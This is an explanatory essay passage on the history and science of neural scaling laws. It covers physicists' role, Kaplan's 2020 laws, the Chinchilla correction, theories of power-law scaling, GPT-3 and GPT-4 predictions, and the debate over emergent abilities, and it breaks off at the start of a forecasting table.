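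The physics-trained doubters of scaling have different reasons for their doubts. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in 2012 that general intelligence needs a philosophical advance, which more computing power will not supply. Hossenfelder answered Aschenbrenner's essay by pointing to limits on energy and data. Succi and the physical chemist Peter Coveney used the scaling laws themselves to argue that large language models improve too slowly to become reliable.

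Roberts has milder doubts about scaling. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that he thinks scale is hugely important, but he joined OpenAI because he expected new ideas to matter too. In the same interview, he imagined that scaling would "terminate" within five years, either because it had succeeded or because it had become impractical. He reasoned that if each model costs many times more than the last, one will eventually cost more than the world produces in a year, and developers will probably have to stop well before that.

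This is as much a physicist's argument as Kaplan's. Physics students learn to look for simple laws, and they also learn that each law works only within a certain range. Roberts made the second point about the gas law, which physicists call "ideal" because it is a toy model that needs corrections. Training that teaches both lessons could lead a person to extend a trend line or to ask where it must bend.

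In a published conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them gives an older example of physicists dividing in this way: in 1939, Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of a nuclear bomb because it seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously. All three had much the same evidence.

Some people are hard to classify by their training or their views on scaling. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, studied both physics and computer science as an undergraduate. Roberts's interviewer quoted Karpathy as saying that AI systems are five or six orders of magnitude less efficient than brains. That could be a reason to doubt scaling or a sign of how much AI systems can still improve.

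The order in which people adopted the belief in scaling counts against physics as its source. Amodei took it partly from Coates and Sutskever, neither of whom is a physicist, and passed it on to Kaplan. Kaplan added a demand for the exact formula, and his own account of what physics taught him is believable on that point.

### Other explanations

Midha counted four physicists among Anthropic's first seven co-founders. Amodei did not dispute the figure, although he had named only himself, Kaplan and McCandlish when he talked to Patel. If one in ten potential founders of an AI company had a physics background and the seven had joined independently, the chance of getting four or more physicists would be about 0.3 percent. The high number of physicists therefore seems to need an explanation.

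But they did not join independently. Amodei knew Kaplan, and in the co-founders' conversation Kaplan recalls helping to recruit McCandlish. Amodei described later hiring in the same way, saying that several founders were physicists, that "we knew a lot of other physicists", and that the company might have had 30 or 40 by 2023. The count therefore reflects a circle of friends, and one chance friendship could have produced much of it. It is also a count of founders, not of people who extrapolate trends. Amodei told Midha that Anthropic has statistics showing that hiring physicists works, but he did not give them, and success in the job would not show that physics had taught anyone to extend curves.

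Kaplan gives another explanation, that he came from outside AI. In the 1960s and 1970s AI researchers had a reputation for promising thinking machines within months, and funding and interest then collapsed in what became known as an AI winter. Kaplan told Nature and Science Podcast that people in the field had since become afraid of "crying wolf", whereas he lacked that "collective trauma" and could look with "fresh eyes". One of his co-founders remembers AI researchers as "psychologically damaged" by the winter. Another says physicists had an advantage because they "are very arrogant" and used to grand schemes.

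If being an outsider was what mattered, a chemist or a journalist would have done just as well, and Clark fits that explanation better than the one about physics. The remark about arrogance suggests that physics, or at least its culture, did matter. One of the founders also says that most of academia had become averse to risk, "other than maybe theoretical physics". But outsider status can't fully explain the habit either, since Sutskever took his doctorate in a leading neural network group and was as confident about scaling as anyone.

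Access to computing power is a third possible explanation. Researchers without Baidu's resources could not have run the experiments that convinced Amodei. Yet the Bell Labs group extrapolated because it had too little computer time. Kaplan also gives the example of Andy Jones, who worked alone, training programs to play the board game Hex on perhaps a single graphics processor, and found straight-line trends. Having a lot of compute seems to matter less than having to decide how to use it. A team planning an expensive training run has a good reason to predict the result first, whatever its members studied.

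The people at OpenAI also had a motive for studying scaling that had little to do with physics and could have led an economist to the same work. According to the co-founders' conversation, the scaling work belonged to the safety team that Amodei had started, which thought that forecasting AI trends would help other people take safety seriously. Someone who worries that AI may become dangerously capable wants to know when that might happen, and a scaling curve is one of the few tools that seem to offer an answer.

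All of this evidence is skewed toward people who became famous for being right. Patel interviewed Amodei as one of the few people who had "seen scaling coming", and researchers whose trends broke a year later don't get such interviews. If a thousand people had extended a thousand different curves in 2015, a few would have been right by luck, and they would now be the ones explaining their method. Amodei himself told Patel that he had been right about some things and wrong about most, and that being right about a tenth of them is enough to put someone "head and shoulders above many people". A study of the habit would have to include the people who had it and failed.

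### Straight lines outside AI

Physicists looked for power laws in many other subjects before they came to AI, with mixed results. From the 1990s onwards they reported power laws in the sizes of cities, fires and earthquakes, in personal wealth, and in the number of links to web pages. The evidence was often data that looked like a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes. These power-law distributions describe how common things of each size are, while an AI scaling law describes how one quantity changes with another.

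Such plots can mislead. A lognormal distribution, which can arise when many random factors multiply together, is a parabola on logarithmic axes. If the parabola is wide and the data cover only part of it, it looks like a straight line, which is the shape of a power law. The two distributions can give very different probabilities for very large events, which are rare in the data and often the reason for making the plot.

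In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter procedure. They first find the size above which a power law fits best and estimate its exponent by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. Then they generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, and reject the power law if fewer than one in ten of these fit it worse than the real data do. Finally, they compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal.

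They applied this test to 24 data sets for which other researchers had proposed power laws. Seven failed, including those for earthquakes, forest fires and wealth. The other 17 passed, which meant only that a power law was possible, and an alternative often fitted about as well. They found the case truly convincing for one data set, the frequency of words in English text.

In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Clauset tested a more famous claim, that nearly all networks are scale-free. In a scale-free network, the number of connections per node follows a power law, so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Many researchers came to accept the claim after the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert popularized the idea in 1999. Broido and Clauset collected almost a thousand social, biological, technological and other networks and graded the evidence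 that each was scale-free. Only 4 percent met the strictest standard. For most of the networks, a lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law.

Barabási replied that nobody should expect a pure power law in a real network, because real networks grow by several processes at once, which bend the curve in ways the theory predicts. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues made a more technical objection in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019). They defined a power law by its behaviour among the most connected nodes and allowed deviations elsewhere. Using estimators suited to that definition, they found that scale-free networks were not nearly so rare.

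Both sides have a point, and their dispute is largely about what a power law is for. Rough agreement in the tail may be enough to reveal a mechanism, but deviations matter for prediction because they determine what happens beyond the data. The floor in a loss curve matters for the same reason.

The record does not show that physicists are especially prone to trusting straight lines on plots. Physics-trained people helped correct the enthusiasm for power laws as well as spread it: Newman is a physicist, Shalizi has a doctorate in physics, and Clauset studied it as an undergraduate. Their tests do not carry over directly to AI because they concern distributions. The closest equivalent for a scaling law is to predict the result of a larger training run and then carry it out, as the Bell Labs group did with its 60,000 digits. This is a harder test than looking at a plot, and most of the power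 laws proposed in other fields were never tested in a similar way.

### What data would settle the question

A researcher could start with everyone who published on neural networks between, say, 2012 and 2017, before scaling had made anyone famous, and record each person's degrees, employer, available computing power and whether they had worked with a known extrapolator. Readers who had not seen this information would then judge from papers and talks of the time whether each person had fitted a trend and extended it. If training in physics produced the habit, physicists should have done this more often than others, even after allowing for employer, computing power and colleagues.

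Such a study would need far more people than the table above lists. If 10 percent of researchers without physics training extrapolated and 20 percent of those with it did, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need more if the groups included clusters of friends who had recruited one another, because they would not count as independent evidence.

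Even a clear difference might reflect the kind of person who chooses physics. Kaplan wanted to build a faster-than-light drive before he had taken a physics course, and perhaps people with such ambitions extend curves whatever they study. One could test this by showing physics, computer science and economics students the same unlabelled curves, with the last part hidden, at the start and end of their degrees. They would say how far the line will continue, whether it has a floor and how sure they are. The physics students' answers should change more than the others' over the degree if physics teaches the habit, but should already differ in the first week if physics only attracts people who have it.

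## What did the 2020 scaling paper find, and why might the line continue?

In January 2020, Kaplan published his findings on how much increasing a model's size helps. He and Sam McCandlish led the research at OpenAI, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Kaplan and colleagues gave formulas exact enough to plan a training run, and worked out where those formulas would have to fail. Two years later, DeepMind overturned their main practical advice.

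### Three power laws

The team trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Those counts exclude the embeddings, a table of numbers that converts each token into input for the network. The models trained on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. A standard run took 250,000 steps of roughly half a million tokens each, so a model went through the whole collection almost six times.

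They then measured how the loss fell as they increased one resource while the others were plentiful.

| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1 percent | six orders of magnitude |
| Training text | 0.095 | 6.4 percent | just over two |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3.4 percent | eight |

Of the three laws, the one for text has the weakest evidence. It comes from a single network of about 700 million parameters, trained on subsets of WebText2, and covers a far shorter range than the other two.

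Most details of the network's design hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrow one with 48. On books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, the loss was higher than on text like their training data, but the gap stayed nearly constant as both losses fell. The type of network did make some difference, since an older type, the LSTM, matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

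### The advice to build bigger models

A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By this rule, a developer with a billion times more compute should make the model 3.7 million times larger and give it only 270 times more text.

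This seems to conflict with the table, where text has the larger exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the conflict and explains that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised stopping training early, when the loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. They calculated that, compared with the usual practice of training to within about 2 percent, this takes a model 2.7 times larger but 65 percent less compute.

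Other developers followed the advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their advice also led to a contradiction. Under the law for text, a given number of tokens limits how low the loss can go, however large the model. If text grows only as C^0.27, that limit falls as about C^(−0.026). But under the law for compute, the loss falls as C^(−0.050), almost twice as steeply, so it would eventually be lower than the law for text allows.

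The paper puts the crossing point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.) It says the first three figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

The paper's own constants support that warning. Its appendix gives the recommended amount of training text as 2 × 10^10 tokens times C^0.27, which makes the two lines cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.67, close to the published figures. The main text uses 4 × 10^10 tokens times C^0.26, because it assumes a larger batch size and no repetition of text. That moves the crossing to about 106,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.49. Roughly doubling the amount of training text therefore increases the compute at the predicted breakdown almost tenfold, because the two lines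 meet at a very small angle.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that by then a model would have extracted all the reliable information in its text, making 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They thought this point was "still many orders of magnitude away". Less than two years later, training Gopher took about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, two-thirds of the amount predicted for the crossing.

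### The Chinchilla correction

DeepMind's researchers suspected that models like Gopher were too large for the amount of text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

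- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted one formula to all the results.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far below 0.73. Parameters and text should therefore grow at about the same rate. The formula was

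L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Putting Gopher's figures into the formula gives a size penalty of 0.05 and a text penalty of 0.22. A model a quarter of the size, trained on a little over four times as much text, would have penalties of 0.09 and 0.14. Its total loss would be 1.92, compared with Gopher's 1.97, for about the same compute.

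Hoffmann and colleagues built that model and called it Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. Some of the gap may have had other causes, since Chinchilla also used an improved training algorithm and its larger training text was more likely to include test material. The team also ran a smaller comparison using the same training method for both models. With 10^21 operations, the 2020 rule called for 4.68 billion parameters and the new one for 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better.

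The new rule also largely removes the contradiction in the 2020 paper. If text grows as C^0.5, the limit set by Kaplan's law for text falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the loss in his law for compute. Much of the predicted breakdown therefore came from the advice to add so little text, and the crossing point was poor evidence that language had run out of information.

The 2020 conjecture of 1.7 for irreducible loss and the 2022 estimate of 1.69 are not on the same scale, because the teams used different text and different tokenizers. The close match therefore doesn't confirm the conjecture.

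### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 team used the same schedule length for all its models and took some of its losses from partway through, before the rate had come down. Those losses were higher than a run planned to end at that point would have reached, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

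Two later papers found a different main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the missing embeddings. By their approximation, a model with a million non-embedding parameters has about 4.7 million embedding parameters, while a model with a billion has about 47 million. From the smaller model to the larger, the count without embeddings grows a thousandfold, but the total grows only about 180-fold. Leaving embeddings out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. The effect is strongest among small models, which made up much of the 2020 sample.

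To check this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models in the size range of the 2020 study and counted parameters as Kaplan had. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they excluded them. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiments instead of simulating them. They traced the discrepancy with Hoffmann to three causes: the 2020 work did not count the compute used by the network's last layer, its warm-up period at the start of training was too long for small models, and it did not tune training settings separately for each model size. When they corrected all three, their results agreed very closely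 with Hoffmann's. Like Pearce and Song, they found that the learning-rate schedule was not essential.

The 2020 team left out embeddings because the points relating loss to model size then fell on a cleaner line. But a cleaner line doesn't always extrapolate better, and the choice biased the advice that developers needed most.

### How fitting choices move a forecast

Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, describes scaling laws as fundamentally about dividing compute between model size and data. Predicting the loss of models far larger than any in the sample is a harder test of a formula. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling research, that the choice of equation, training set-up or fitting method can change a study's conclusions.

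The choice of equation matters most over long distances. Kaplan's law for compute has no floor, while Hoffmann's formula does. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes both as functions of compute alone, which gives these losses:

| Operations used in training | 2020 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
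| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

The curves nearly coincide across a hundredfold range and then separate. The exact gap is unreliable because the text and tokenizers differ, but the curves would separate anyway. The exponents alone are misleading. Pearce and Song put Hoffmann's exponent for compute at 0.155 to 0.178, about three times Kaplan's, yet Hoffmann's formula gives the higher loss at large scale because its exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor.

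Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same equation and almost the same data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data, refitted the formula and challenged the published confidence intervals. The original interval for the third method's exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow for a few hundred training runs. The next table uses both sets of constants to calculate the best way to divide compute, for Gopher's compute budget and for one about 1,700 times larger.

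| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Best model for 10^27 operations | 1.2 trillion parameters, 137 trillion tokens | 3.3 trillion parameters, 50 trillion tokens |
| Loss of that larger model | 1.76 | 1.86 |

The refit nearly reproduces the model that DeepMind built, which is a point in its favour. For the larger budget, the two fits differ almost threefold in both parameters and text, so a company relying on the original fit would seek 87 trillion more tokens than one relying on the refit.

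Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their data. They got different lines when they fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their lowest-loss points separately, and they suspected the best large models might be even smaller. They left the bend out of their forecasts.

A formula that fits the data closely can still be much less accurate outside the range of that data. In one set of tests in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. The paper's new formula had roughly half the error of Hoffmann's inside the range but was only slightly more accurate far outside it.

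It also matters which small models a developer trains. If every test model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of training text rise together, and the results can't show how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs of this kind and used them to predict runs with other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained on average 78 percent of the variation in those runs, and Kaplan's explained 50 percent. This matters in practice because small models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users has good reason to train a small model on more text than either rule recommends.

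### Theories of the straight line

With a good theory, forecasters could know which formula to use and where it should fail. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact" with no satisfying explanation. He offered a guess based on ideas from physics about long-tailed distributions. Language has a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones. Each tenfold increase in scale might let a model learn another stretch of the tail. He said he did not know why the improvement was so smooth.

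He also mentioned a theory of Kaplan's. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their raw form allows. A photograph has millions of pixels, but most combinations of pixels are meaningless, so real photographs occupy a much smaller space, called a manifold. Its dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which the data can vary.

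In this theory, a network divides the manifold into small cells and makes a simple approximation in each. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. For common kinds of network and loss, the error falls with the fourth power of the width, so halving the width cuts the error sixteenfold. Combining the two gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d).

If d is 4, using 16 times as many parameters cuts the error by a factor of 16. If d is 40, the same cut takes about a trillion times as many parameters. A small exponent would therefore be a sign of complicated data. The theory also predicts that the size of the largest model that still follows the power law should grow exponentially with d, so the line might be long.

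Sharma and Kaplan tested this by having small networks imitate a randomly generated network whose number of inputs they controlled. The dimension they measured inside the small networks closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. The theory also worked fairly well for a simple image classifier. For language, the 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. This does not refute the theory, because they had predicted only that the exponent would be at least 4/d. They admitted, though, that a match "would have been more exciting". Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20.

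The Chinchilla correction makes the match worse. The theory concerns loss above the floor, for which Hoffmann's exponent is 0.34, and that implies a dimension of about 12. The inequality still holds, but it is so loose that it gives almost no guidance about language models.

Sharma and Kaplan expect scaling to end when the model overfits a limited data set or its loss nears the floor. They also suggest that the manifold may be shaped like a pancake, with thin extra dimensions that only a very large model can resolve. In that case, the slope could change while the loss is still well above the floor.

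Kaplan, Yasaman Bahri and others extended the theory in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), which separates two kinds of scaling. If a developer keeps adding data to a model of fixed size, the loss approaches that model's limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. If the model's size is effectively unlimited and the amount of data limits performance, the exponent is smaller and depends on the structure of the data. The same two patterns appear when the developer enlarges the model instead, with the data either fixed or effectively unlimited. A bend in a scaling curve may therefore mean only that a different resource has become scarce.

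In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the physicists Alexander Maloney, Dan Roberts and James Sully studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its artificial data has many features whose strengths follow a power law, so a few are strong and most are weak. A simple network learns the strong features first, and its loss follows a power law in whichever is scarcer, parameters or training examples. Increasing both together works best, as Hoffmann found in practice. The loss levels off once the feature strengths stop following the power law.

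*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and others, proposes an explanation close to Amodei's guess. It treats knowledge as a list of separate pieces that a model has either learned or not. The kth most useful piece is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors on the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.34, learning ten times as many pieces leaves 46 percent of the avoidable loss. Sudden gains in particular abilities can average out to a smooth curve, which continues until the useful pieces run out or their frequencies stop following the power law.

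This theory also predicts that the exponent for data is α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for parameters, because a model must see a rare piece often enough to learn it. Hoffmann's α gives a prediction of 0.25, not far from his fitted value of 0.28. The 2024 refit gives a prediction of 0.26, but its fitted value is 0.37. Whether the prediction matches the fitted value therefore depends on which fit is used.

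These explanations all trace the exponent largely to the data, while Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, traces it to the network. A language model has to represent far more features than its width (the length of its internal lists of numbers), so the features overlap and interfere. Liu finds that this interference adds a loss inversely proportional to the width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, which makes the exponent for parameters one-third, close to Hoffmann's 0.34.

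The disagreement matters for forecasts. If the exponent comes from the data, a new type of network will shift the line but hardly change its slope, while better training text might change the slope more. If the exponent comes from interference inside the network, a different design could make the line steeper. A commenter on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* writes that, to a physicist, the exponent is more informative about the system than the constants are. But a forecaster also needs the constants, especially the floor, and these theories do not predict its value for real text.

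Several different mechanisms can produce a power law, so finding a power law does not show which mechanism is at work. The theories make it reasonable to expect the next stretch of the line to resemble the last. They also give reasons for the line to end, but where it ends depends on quantities that nobody has measured reliably for language, such as the number of useful pieces of knowledge or the thickness of the manifold.

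Kaplan and colleagues hoped that someone would find a "statistical mechanics" that explained their scaling laws, like the one that explains the gas law. They acknowledged in an appendix to the 2020 paper that, without such a theory, it was hard to tell when the scaling laws could be trusted. Language models still don't have one.

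## Did the years 2019 to 2023 bear the scaling hypothesis out?

Researchers had no theory to predict how far the scaling trend would continue, so they could find out only by training larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) were the main tests.

GPT-2, released in 2019, translated French poorly, but Amodei was impressed that it could do so at all. He told Midha that its translations were almost worse than swapping each word for its dictionary entry, so people were right to call it a bad translator. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI had tried to keep only English text in GPT-2's training data and that just 10 megabytes of French had slipped through. GPT-2's ability to translate after seeing so little French was a reason to wonder what a larger model would do.

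### Loss from GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues, who included Kaplan and Amodei, compared its loss with that of smaller models, some with as few as 100,000 parameters. They found that the power law from Kaplan's 2020 paper continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

A model could also lower its loss by learning trivial quirks of its training text, so the team tested GPT-3 on other tasks. The table compares its results with GPT-2's when the prompts contained no worked examples.

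| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), percent correct | 4 | 14.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), overlap with the right answer | 55 | 81.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), perplexity | 8.63 | 3.00 |
| News text (Penn Treebank), perplexity | 35.8 | 20.5 |

Earlier in 2020, other researchers had noticed that doubling the size of the best model raised accuracy on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that making hardware and data orders of magnitude larger was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68 to 76 percent, and to 86 percent when the prompt included examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. The new format accounted for some of the gain. With it, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. Some of LAMBADA had also leaked into the training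 text, although Brown and colleagues judged the effect negligible.

Performance did not improve on every task, and GPT-3 still did badly on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the overall pattern was regular enough that a participant quoted in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) said it "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

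DeepMind's Gopher soon broke the pattern. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plotted loss against model size and found a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher, with 280 billion, "noticeably deviates" from it. Either Gopher had trained on too little text, as the Chinchilla team concluded, or the power law was failing. For models of these three sizes trained on 300 billion tokens, Hoffmann's formula gives losses of 2.40, 2.10 and 1.97. A straight line through the first two would put Gopher at 1.77. By the same formula, a model of Gopher's size could reach 1.75 with unlimited text, so a shortage of text is enough to explain the gap.

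GPT-4 was a stricter test because OpenAI made its prediction in advance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This meant extrapolating by a factor of at least 10,000, compared with at most five for the Bell Labs group in 1993. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

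OpenAI published a chart of this result but not GPT-4's size, its compute or the numerical error, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. The company had also spent much of the project developing training methods that behave the same way at every scale. The trend continued partly because of this engineering, which is useful for planning a training run but makes the result less like the discovery of a natural law.

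The extrapolators were right about loss, since a smooth curve fitted to small models predicted the loss of a very large one. The 2020 formula did need revising. OpenAI added a floor to the predicted loss, and Chinchilla changed how compute should be split between model size and training data.

### Predicting particular abilities

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write code. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

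−average(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants (this α is not the exponent). Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The pass rate then goes from 1 percent to 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent. The logarithm shows steady progress throughout, but someone who only checked whether the model usually succeeded would see nothing until the fourth model.

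OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't cover problems that the small models never solve, which matter most for predicting what new things a larger model will do.

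The slope of such a line also depends on how many attempts the test allows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies a similar formula to the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. As the number of attempts grows, the fitted exponent rises from 0.12 to 0.38. With a thousand times more compute, the part of that chance's negative logarithm that compute can reduce falls by 57 percent at the lower exponent and by more than 90 percent at the higher one.

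Extrapolation failed on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had fallen as models grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

### Were the new abilities really sudden?

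*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic, answering exam questions and benefiting from step-by-step reasoning.

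The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also scored no better than chance. Then Google's PaLM, which used the same basic design as GPT-3 with about eight times the compute, scored clearly above chance. This supports the scaling hypothesis, because scale worked where experts had expected to need a new idea. But it also shows that smaller models' results can be a poor guide to how a larger model will perform.

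Amodei and Kaplan had already acknowledged the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which they wrote with Ganguli, Hernandez and others. They argued that predictable loss goes together with unpredictable abilities. GPT-3 models with under 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

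Much of this suddenness may come from the way researchers mark the answers, according to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If the loss per token is L, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−L), and the chance of getting n tokens right in a row is about e^(−nL). Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, each digit is one token, and each larger model halves the loss:

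| Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

A researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer to a short test will see no success from the first two models and then a sudden gain, even though counting the wrong digits in the same answers would show steady progress.

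Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits, the jumps in arithmetic scores disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

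Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. They found that loss on six emergent tasks was already improving while the scores stayed flat, but said this neither explained the jumps nor predicted where they would occur. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the right answer. That measure can improve gradually, but the paper still found a tipping point at a certain level of pretraining loss. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and climbs smoothly on another.

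The smooth measure helps a forecaster only if someone is tracking it beforehand, as OpenAI did successfully for HumanEval. This would not have helped with an ability that nobody had thought to test, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user happens to ask. The jump can also be what matters in practice, since a sum is correct only if every digit is right.

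In 2023, Amodei told Patel that loss is "super predictable" while specific abilities are "actually very hard to predict". He said a model's chance of adding correctly might climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it gets a sum right, so "some continuous process" may lie behind the jump in ability, but he admitted he did not understand it.

### What other forecasters expected

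In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to forecast AI progress on four tests, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. He scored the first round in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022).

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
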